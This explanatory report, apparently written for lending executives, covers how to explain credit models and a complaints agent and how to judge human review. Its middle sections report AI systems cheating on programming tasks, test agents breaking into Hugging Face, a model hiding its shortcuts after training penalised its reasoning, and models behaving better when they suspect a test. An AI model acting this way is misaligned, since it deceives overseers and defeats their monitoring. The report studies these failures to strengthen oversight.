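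The format of an explanation may matter. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with help from an AI system, and explanations that pointed to particular parts of the evidence did not make them rely more on wrong advice. The lender could show an underwriter the credit-file entries behind "missed payments", so that the underwriter can notice if they belong to someone else with the same name. The underwriter could not notice this from a bar chart. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) called SHAP charts "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", though another view was that a chart would at least show a customer where to inquire further.

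### The case for readable models

The lender could avoid most of these problems by using a model that people can read. A scorecard might add 3 points for each missed payment and 2 points if repayments exceed 40% of take-home pay, and the lender would refuse anyone who scores 8 or more. Someone with two missed payments and repayments above 40% scores 8, and that sum is the complete and exact reason for the refusal. An algorithm still chooses the facts and their points by fitting the scorecard to repayment records.

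Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like this. A post-hoc explanation can't always match a complex model, or the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and no one knows which. She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table.

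Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, nearly three-quarters of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

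The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models for the same data. When outcomes are hard to predict, some of these models are likely to be simple, so *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

### The case for complex models

A lender using a less accurate credit model refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more who can't, and making the model readable doesn't help those people. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make a strong version of this argument. They trained a complex model on the American credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 facts about each. An unrestricted lender using this model would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Forcing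 the lender to use a very simple model narrowed this gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

They then let the lender keep a complex model if a simplified description of it passed a regulator's check. Checking a general description of the model's average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points. Checking a description focused on the facts most closely related to differences between groups cut it almost to zero, and the predictions remained good. On this evidence, a regulator that knows which harm to look for can get a fairer result from a complex model than from a simple one.

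Readable models don't guarantee better oversight either. Krishna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that popular "glass-box" models, which developers call readable, can contain curves too irregular for anyone to interpret or compare with what they know. On six datasets, models with simpler curves were about as accurate as standard models of this type, so the irregularity may often be unnecessary.

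### Choosing between them

Much of the dispute depends on which readable model researchers tested. Blattner and colleagues used a linear formula with a few facts. Pratama and Tseng's only readable model was also a weighted sum. On 6,517 test applications, it wrongly classed 570 good borrowers as future defaulters and missed 473 actual defaults. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made 44 and 370 of these mistakes. Their much more elaborate combination of five models made 40 and 364. Giving up readability greatly reduced errors, but the extra complexity of combining five models reduced them only slightly further.

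Better readable models may close most of the accuracy gap with complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be readable, matched XGBoost, a popular complex method, on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions such as default, no method was consistently best, and no measured property of the data reliably predicted which would be. Testing one readable method is therefore not enough to show that readable models are too inaccurate.

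Rudin suggests requiring companies that introduce complex models to report how accurate readable ones would be. An executive can demand this without waiting for a law. Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans a month, 500 of those borrowers default under the complex model, and each default costs £3,000. If the best readable model would lead to 510 defaults, using it would cost an extra £30,000 a month. In return, the lender could give exact reasons to the 10,000 people it refuses, and reviewers could look for bad rules before the model goes live. If the readable model would lead to 600 defaults, the extra cost would be £300,000 a month, and 100 more people would be in debt they can't repay. The lender should then probably keep the complex model and test it for specific harms. In both cases, it should also count the good borrowers each model would refuse.

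The executive should insist on a readable model when errors seriously hurt people, the inputs fit in a manageable table of facts, and the loss of accuracy is small. The case is even stronger when performance is hard to test, as in lending, because a bad rule could stay in use for a long time if no one can read it. For the example lender's credit model, a readable model is the sensible starting point, and the developers should have to show what a complex one would add.

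### Questions to ask about an explanation chart

- Which method produced this chart, and are the numbers shares of the prediction or rates of change?
- Whom does it compare the applicant with: everyone who applied, or the people we approved?
- Did it use the same model version and data as the original decision?
- Did anyone band, merge or leave out facts before running it?
- Do the top three reasons stay the same if you run it again, or use another method?
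- If you change the top fact and rerun the model, does the decision change?
- Could an important fact be missing because the model uses something closely related to it?
- What are the approval and default rates for the groups we're worried about?
- If a language model wrote the customer's letter, what checked it against the figures?
- Which readable models did you try, and how many more people would the best of them have got wrong?

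## Explaining what a language model or agent did

The methods that explain a credit score work poorly on the example lender's other system, the complaints agent. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of £120 in late fees because she was in hospital when her payments were due, and the agent refuses. To find out why, the lender can ask the agent, read any reasoning it wrote before deciding, or have someone inspect the calculations inside the model. Asking is easiest but gives the weakest evidence, and the lender will rarely be able to inspect the calculations.

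### Why the methods for scoring models fall short

Software computes a Shapley value by withholding facts from a model and measuring how the score changes. This suits the credit model, which takes the same facts about every applicant and returns one number. A complaint is free text, so the software would have to delete words instead. Deleting "not" from "I was not told about the fee" reverses the meaning, while deleting most other words changes little. The agent's output is a letter, so someone also has to choose what to measure, such as how likely a refusal is or how cold the reply sounds, and different words may affect each.

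Agents are even harder to explain, because each step depends on the ones before it. If the software deletes the sentence about the hospital, the agent may never open the refund policy's page on illness, which would change everything it does afterwards. If the agent opened the right page but misread it, a list of influential words in the complaint won't show the mistake.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on both kinds of system. On a simple classification task, SHAP and LIME ranked the facts consistently, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). On agents doing multi-step tasks, such as handling airline customers' requests, the methods could show which general habits were associated with success over many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

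Traces worked better. A language model checked each run's trace against a list of possible faults, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and this fault was associated with a 49% lower chance of success. That doesn't prove that the fault caused the failures, since a hard task could cause both. But it gives a reviewer something specific to look for, such as a letter that mentions one late fee after an account lookup returned two.

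Shapley values can still help explain what an agent did. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes them for an agent's tools by running the agent with different sets of tools available and comparing the responses. Like SHAP, it tries only a sample of the possible sets. The lender might learn that the policy search affected the refusal far more than the account lookup did, but not which paragraph the agent relied on or whether that paragraph applied.

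According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), researchers do not yet have a common test for comparing methods like these across different agents and kinds of behaviour, and behaviour can have one main cause or a chain of them. A supplier that promises to find the "root cause" of every bad reply should have to show that it can do so on complaints where staff already know what went wrong.

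### Asking the model afterwards

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. When staff ask the agent why it refused the £120, their question becomes part of the text, and the model generates a new, plausible answer. The model kept no record of what caused the refusal, and nothing forces its answer to match the cause. If the original conversation is still open, the model can draw on some results of its earlier calculations, so the answer may be right. If staff paste the transcript into a new conversation a month later, the model has to infer the cause from the transcript, much as any other reader would.

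Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that one of them misdescribed how it had done a simple sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, separately from learning how to add.

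The lender can test the agent's explanations itself with little effort. Staff can take 20 complaints in which the agent paid a refund, edit the transcripts so that it appears to have refused, and ask it why. If the agent gives fluent reasons for refusals it never made, its explanations of real refusals deserve little trust.

Such answers can still suggest what to test. Suppose the agent says it refused the refund because the customer sent no proof of her hospital stay. Staff can add proof to the file and rerun the complaint 20 times on a copy of the system that can't make real payments. If the agent refuses 18 times without the proof and 17 times with it, the stated reason is probably wrong. If refusals fall to three, the missing proof matters, at least for the version running now. Until staff have run this test, the letter to the customer should leave out the agent's explanation and rely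 on the refund policy and the facts in the trace, which anyone can check.

### Reading what the model wrote as it worked

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The model reads this text as it continues writing, so the text can affect the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. The model may need the text to solve hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication.

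For the late fees, the reasoning might include a sentence like "the policy covers hospital stays of at least seven days and this customer stayed five". The trace would already show that the agent had opened the policy, but from this sentence staff can see which rule it seems to have applied. If the policy actually requires three days, they have found a mistake that may affect other customers.

Monitors can use the same text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) examined cheating on programming tasks by OpenAI's o3-mini and found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning could catch far more than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was a weaker model than o3-mini. o3-mini is now old, but reasoning is still valuable evidence. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging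 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them, but it wasn't running.

A model's written reasons for an answer or action can differ from what led to it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises early evidence that written reasoning is often unfaithful. In 2023, one team showed that models could pick an answer because of a superficial cue in the question, then justify it in writing on other grounds. Another team cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the models could still reach the correct answer, so some of the written steps can't have been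 necessary.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that omitted the actual reason for it.

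Newer models vary widely in how often they mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download, in 41,832 runs, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Studies use different questions and hints, so we can't tell from these figures how much models have improved since 2025. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so the lender has good reason to run the test on its own complaints.

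To test whether an agent's reasoning shows why it refuses refunds, staff could take 200 past complaints in which it pays one and add a line to each account's notes: "Previous handler thought this claim was weak." Suppose the agent now refuses 40 of them. Its answers vary from run to run, so staff would also need to rerun the 200 without the note. If eight of those become refusals, the note probably caused about 32 of the 40. If the agent's reasoning mentions the note in only ten of the 40, about eight of the other 30 might be chance, and the note would account for the remaining 22 or so. Staff who relied on the reasoning to find out why the agent refused would then be wrong about more than half of the 40 refusals.

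A good result would be less informative, because an odd line in the notes is easy to mention and other influences are harder to put into words. The lender already has reason to worry about how the agent treats customers who write in poor English. To test this, staff can write each of 100 complaints twice, once in fluent English and once in broken English with the same facts, and compare the refunds. If the agent refuses refunds more often for the broken English versions, the lender has found unfair treatment, whatever the reasoning contains.

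Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything to induce it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard test questions. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. The lender could ask its agent whether the policy entitles a customer to a refund, and then whether the policy rules one out. If the agent says yes to both, at least one of its arguments is a rationalisation or a mistake. The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

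The researchers Parcalabescu and Frank raise a fair objection to all these tests, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. The tests compare outputs with other outputs, so they measure consistency rather than what happens inside the model. They can show that a piece of reasoning leaves out a cause, but they can't show that any particular piece of reasoning is complete.

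### The training accident at Google

Penalising models for bad reasoning may not fix this. Models sometimes take shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good mark without properly doing the task. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google discovered this risk by accident when, during one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning.

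Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. A manager who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end, and someone reading its reasoning would have had no warning of these.

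In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The affected run was small and produced no model that Google sells, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why.

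The lender doesn't train its agent, but it could create a weaker form of the same pressure if it tries several versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one whose reasoning worries compliance staff least. With that version, the agent may be refusing people fairly, or it may only be writing less about its reasons. Staff should choose between versions by checking the agent's refunds and replies, and use its reasoning only to investigate. The lender should also ask its provider whether any training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text.

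### Less reasoning to read

Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker source of evidence in some of the newest models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For written reasoning to help with this, according to Davies and Bearman, the model has to need it for complex work, people have to be able to read it, and it has to match the model's calculation. A monitor then has to catch the harm, and do so better than it would by watching actions alone.

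OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI released the model despite this. Google called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it described the reasoning as still legible and informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK institute, found that frontier systems are becoming harder to monitor.

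Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish on each of these points. At least one company has reported on each point, but none has reported on all of them. Most of the figures come from the developers' own private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce them or compare the companies. A lender choosing between agents therefore can't look up which one's reasoning is more trustworthy.

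### When the provider shows only a summary

Many deployers never see the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that providers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. A provider may instead show customers a short summary, usually written by another language model.

Suppose the agent writes 1,500 words about the late fees and the lender receives a 60-word summary. The summary might read, "Reviewed the account and the refund policy, and found the claim ineligible." That could be accurate and still leave out the seven-day rule that the agent misread. The reasoning itself can also omit something that influenced the decision. If a decisive influence appears in the reasoning 60% of the time, and the summary includes it in 70% of those cases, staff will see it 42% of the time.

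So the lender should run the planted-hint test on whatever text it receives. It should also find out whether its traces contain the original reasoning, a summary or neither. Providers can grant fuller access. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. A lender with 10,000 complaints a month is unlikely to get the same terms, but it could ask for the original reasoning in a few dozen disputed cases a year.

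If the provider refuses, the lender still has the trace of the agent's tool calls. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing what an agent wrote with what it did at each step. If the agent wrote that it checked the policy but the trace contains no policy lookup, its summary is false. Software can find such cases without anyone judging the quality of the reasoning.

### Inspecting the internals

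Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model did by examining its internal calculations. A neuron is a small unit in the model that combines many numbers into one, which may be high whenever the text is about illness, for example. A feature is a pattern inside the model that matches something a person would recognise, such as illness or a refusal, and it may be one neuron or a combination of many. Circuit tracing maps how features influence each other between the prompt and the answer.

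This was how Anthropic's researchers knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its arithmetic was wrong. In the same work, they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas features were part of the cause of the original answer. This experiment is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation from the model that mentioned Texas.

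The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts could take hours of work. A complaint with its account notes and policy pages runs to thousands of words, which the agent processes over several steps. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that methods of this kind still explain one step at a time.

Work in 2026 suggests that a model's neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Researchers had generally believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained a second model to separate them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that about 90% of those in one downloadable language model have one main job, if positive and negative values count separately.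 Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for the largest models, mapping them should cost less. But knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why one customer didn't get her £120.

The lender can't do any of this with the agent it bought, because it doesn't have the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the supplier built the agent on another company's model, the supplier may not have them either.

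A lender could instead run a model with public weights on its own machines, but it would then need specialists to interpret the results and would have to handle the security and upkeep that it now pays the provider for. That is hard to justify for refunds of up to £200. The lender could more realistically ask whether the provider runs detectors on the model's internals, as some developers have begun to do in live products, and whether customers can receive the alerts.

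### Models that suspect a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and developers study this ability, called test awareness, by examining the models' internal workings. The better a model can tell tests from ordinary use, the less useful a good test result is for predicting how it will treat customers.

Anthropic measured this in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects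 that Anthropic reports almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suspicion alone is far more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This is compatible with the 43% figure because a model can consider that possibility without changing its behavior.

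*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of the effect. It describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

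The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from one task and a couple of days' work. The model may also have taken the line as a request to be careful, which would be a fairly innocent reason to behave better. The gap matters more than the reason to a buyer relying on the test, because a buyer who saw only the 7% would expect about a fifth of the cheating that happened without the line.

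The lender's own figures could mislead it in the same way. Suppose it tests the agent on 500 saved complaints and finds five mistakes, a rate of 1%. If the agent treated 400 of the complaints as tests and handled those correctly, all five mistakes came from the other 100. With real customers, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be nearer 5%, or 500 mistakes a month instead of 100. The lender can't see which complaints the agent treated as tests, though the agent's reasoning may contain clues if the lender receives it.

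The company can make the tests more like ordinary work by running real past complaints, with full account histories, through the same tools and instructions as live cases. It can also run the set twice, once with a line announcing a test. Any large difference in the results is a warning that the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. A small difference doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

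The random sample of live cases that staff already read each month is the better check. If the error rate is 1% on the saved complaints but staff find 12 mistakes in 300 live cases, or 4%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Possible causes include test awareness and harder complaints this month than in the saved set. The accountable executive should use the 4% when deciding whether the agent may keep paying refunds, without waiting for the cause to be found.

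## What human reviewers catch and miss

Companies often respond to doubts about a model by adding human review, in which a person examines individual decisions and has the power to change them. Article 14 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to make such review possible. How well it protects customers depends on how many cases reviewers get, what they can find out about each one, and what happens to them when they disagree with the model.

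### From approving everything to watching the whole

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consulted on sound practices for AI in finance. Its draft describes several forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves every decision. With a "human on the loop", the system decides most cases and people step in periodically or when necessary, such as when the system has low confidence in its answer. A "human in command" decides how much the system may do alone and manages its overall effects. The FSB considers this last form suitable for agents.

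These arrangements make different demands on the people involved.

| | Approving every decision | Reviewing referred cases | Watching the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Rises with every extra case | Depends on how many cases the rule refers | Fairly steady, but someone must always be free to respond |
| Information | The full file for each case | The full file and the reason for the referral | Error rates, results by customer group, alerts, samples |
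| Skill | Enough to decide the case without the model | The same, for harder cases | Statistics, and knowledge of how the system fails |
| Freedom to disagree | Can change a decision without penalty | Can also hold a case and ask for more evidence | Can restrict or halt the system without waiting for consent |

Referral is the usual compromise, but reviewers see only the cases that meet the referral rule. Suppose the example lender refers applicants whose credit scores are close to the cut-off. If the model wrongly gives very low scores to people who have just changed jobs, the lender will refuse them without an underwriter seeing their files. To find such mistakes, the lender also has to refer a random sample of applicants with very low scores.

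The complaints agent needs a different rule. The FSB suggests human approval for agents' transactions above a certain value. If the lender's staff reviewed every refund over £100, they would catch large overpayments but no wrongful refusals, because a refused claim pays £0. Basing the rule on the amount claimed would catch both.

### Following the model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer may approve a wrong decision because the model recommended it, or overlook a problem because the model didn't flag it. Some people instead reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

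*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by University of Michigan professor Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff could ignore the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for. He adds that the policies also cause harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame frontline staff when it fails.

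Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it. He relies on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. In one case he cites, staff overrode many of a system's errors, so review can work, but a company shouldn't assume that its own does.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted how well each person would perform as an employee or borrower.

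Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually performed. One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

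The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which discriminated. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. The advice still changed who got chosen. People deciding alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and the generic AI led the professionals to discriminate against both women and Italians.

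Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But those preferences influenced decisions about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, so the professionals seem to have applied their usual biases rather than used the AI to indulge them further. The setting was also artificial. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and earned a few euros, whereas a real underwriter can phone an applicant's employer and could lose a job over a bad loan. Still, a model can clearly influence the people who check it even when they have been warned that it discriminates.

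### Why adding a person can add mistakes

A reviewer improves on a model only by correcting more mistakes than they add. If the model is usually right, the reviewer must overrule it at a much higher rate when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the lender refers 2,000 applications to its underwriters, and the model would have decided 200 of them wrongly. The underwriters correct half of those, which removes 100 mistakes, but they also reverse 5% of the 1,800 sound decisions, which adds 90. The review leaves only ten fewer mistakes. If the underwriters reversed 6% of the sound decisions, they would add 108 mistakes, and customers would be worse off overall than if the model had decided alone.

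*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. People who were good at the task presumably also knew better when to ignore the AI.

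The systems in these experiments are now old. Better models make fewer mistakes and outperform people at more tasks, so the hotel-review pattern may have become more common. In the 2026 experiment on written explanations, people still followed most of the wrong advice.

Beating both the person and the model, though, is the hardest of the three goals for oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The easier ones are taking over when a system fails and catching its errors. An underwriter who takes over when the credit agency's data feed breaks is useful even if the model usually makes better decisions. Measuring total accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. A lender might reasonably accept a few more bad loans if its reviewers reverse a larger number of wrongful refusals.

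### A signature without a review

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, how the insurer Cigna had handled these reviews for some cheaper tests and treatments. A computer compared each claim with a list of procedures that Cigna accepted for each illness. Doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

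Cigna called this description "incorrect" and said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims. ProPublica describes a list that people drew up, and its reporting does not show that the system was a learned model. The case is therefore evidence about human review rather than about AI, but a company could run the same process with a model in place of the list.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. A doctor who opened every file would have ranked last. The company also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unexamined.

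One patient who did appeal was a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he would have been unlikely to have one without a test. It took seven months for the case to reach an outside doctor with no stake in the original decision, who found the test justified after reading the relevant information in the patient's medical record. Cigna eventually paid.

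ProPublica later reported that customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are mostly for older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These refusals came from a different process, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of all refusals would be overturned. The result still suggests that a second review can change many decisions.

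### How many cases a team can review

Overseers usually have many cases to review on a tight schedule, Green told the Financial Times (reproduced in Ford School, 2025). The lender can calculate in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. If it refers 10% of its 20,000 monthly applications and each takes 15 minutes, reviewers need 500 hours a month. A full-time reviewer has perhaps 120 hours a month for cases after meetings, training and leave, so the lender needs about four reviewers.

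| Share referred | Cases a month | Hours needed at 15 minutes each | Reviewers needed | Time per case with four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | 500 | 4.2 | 14.4 minutes |
| 30% | 6,000 | 1,500 | 12.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| 100% | 20,000 | 5,000 | 41.7 | 1.4 minutes |

Referrals could easily rise to 30% in a recession, when more applicants have scores near the cut-off. Reviewers would then have the least time for each case just when the economy had changed and the model was most likely to be wrong. In under five minutes, a reviewer can compare the form with the credit file but can't ring an employer or ask about an odd payment. The monthly report might still show, accurately, that a person had reviewed every referred application.

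If the four reviewers kept to 15 minutes a case, they would finish 1,920 cases and leave 4,080 applicants waiting, which is more than two months' work. The lender could borrow trained staff from elsewhere, accept fewer applications, or narrow the referral rule and let the model decide more cases alone. Each option has drawbacks, and the chief credit officer should weigh them and choose. Otherwise the reviewers will deal with the backlog themselves by reading faster. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for accountants, advise boards to ask how many AI decisions people review and what happens when there are more than they can handle.

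For the agent, reviewing all 10,000 complaints at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. That is work for about 21 people, and the lender might as well have them answer the complaints instead.

### Telling real review from a formality

The share of decisions that reviewers change is the easiest figure to collect. The FSB advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and when their overrides suggest the system is wrong in many cases. A low rate is ambiguous, since reviewers who change 2% of decisions may have an excellent model or may not be reading the files.

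Hiding the model's answer from reviewers helps show whether it influences their decisions. A lender could take 200 applications referred to its underwriters and, for a randomly chosen half, show them everything except the model's score and recommendation. If the underwriters depart from the model in 15 of the 100 hidden cases and in only three of the others, seeing its answer is probably changing their decisions. The model may be right in some of those 15 cases, so someone senior should examine them before the lender concludes that its influence is harmful.

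The lender should also break down overrides by customer group, because the professionals in the European experiment had their own biases. When reviewers approve people the model would have refused, the lender can check a year later how many repaid.

Time per case is stronger evidence of how carefully reviewers work when it is very short, as at Cigna. Averages can mislead. If half of the cases take one minute and half take 28, the average of 14.5 minutes looks adequate, but half of the applicants have barely had a review. A reviewer can also leave a file open during lunch, which inflates the recorded time. The log should therefore show which documents the reviewer opened as well as how long the case took.

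As with the monitor's alerts, the lender can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Each month, someone outside the team could add 40 invented applications with wrong recommendations, such as a refusal based on another person's bankruptcy, and 40 with correct ones. Without the correct ones, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the lender does this but not which cases are invented, and the system must keep the invented cases out of the lending figures.

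If the team catches 30 of the 40 errors, its true catch rate is probably between 59% and 87%. Each reviewer would see only about ten errors, so one who catches nine may just have been luckier than one who catches six. The monthly result is useful for judging the process, but judging a person fairly would take many months of results. The test may also overstate the team's usual catch rate, since people who know that errors have been planted may read more carefully.

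A company can have competent reviewers with plenty of time and still discourage them from disagreeing. Suppose an underwriter can accept a recommendation with one click, but an override takes ten more minutes to justify. Someone who overrides 10% of cases finishes about 450 a month, while a colleague who never overrides finishes 480 and looks more productive. In interviews after the European experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions were right.

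An executive can ask for the last 20 overrides and should be able to find out how many a manager reversed and why, whether anyone corrected the model as a result, and what appraisals the reviewers who disagreed with it most often received. The FSB recommends measuring staff on the quality of their oversight decisions and using patterns in their overrides to improve the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

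### How much regulators should rely on review

Some senior regulators now doubt that human review can be the main safeguard. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Members of a group that advises the Bank had already warned that keeping a human in the loop may become strained as firms adopt AI agents (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

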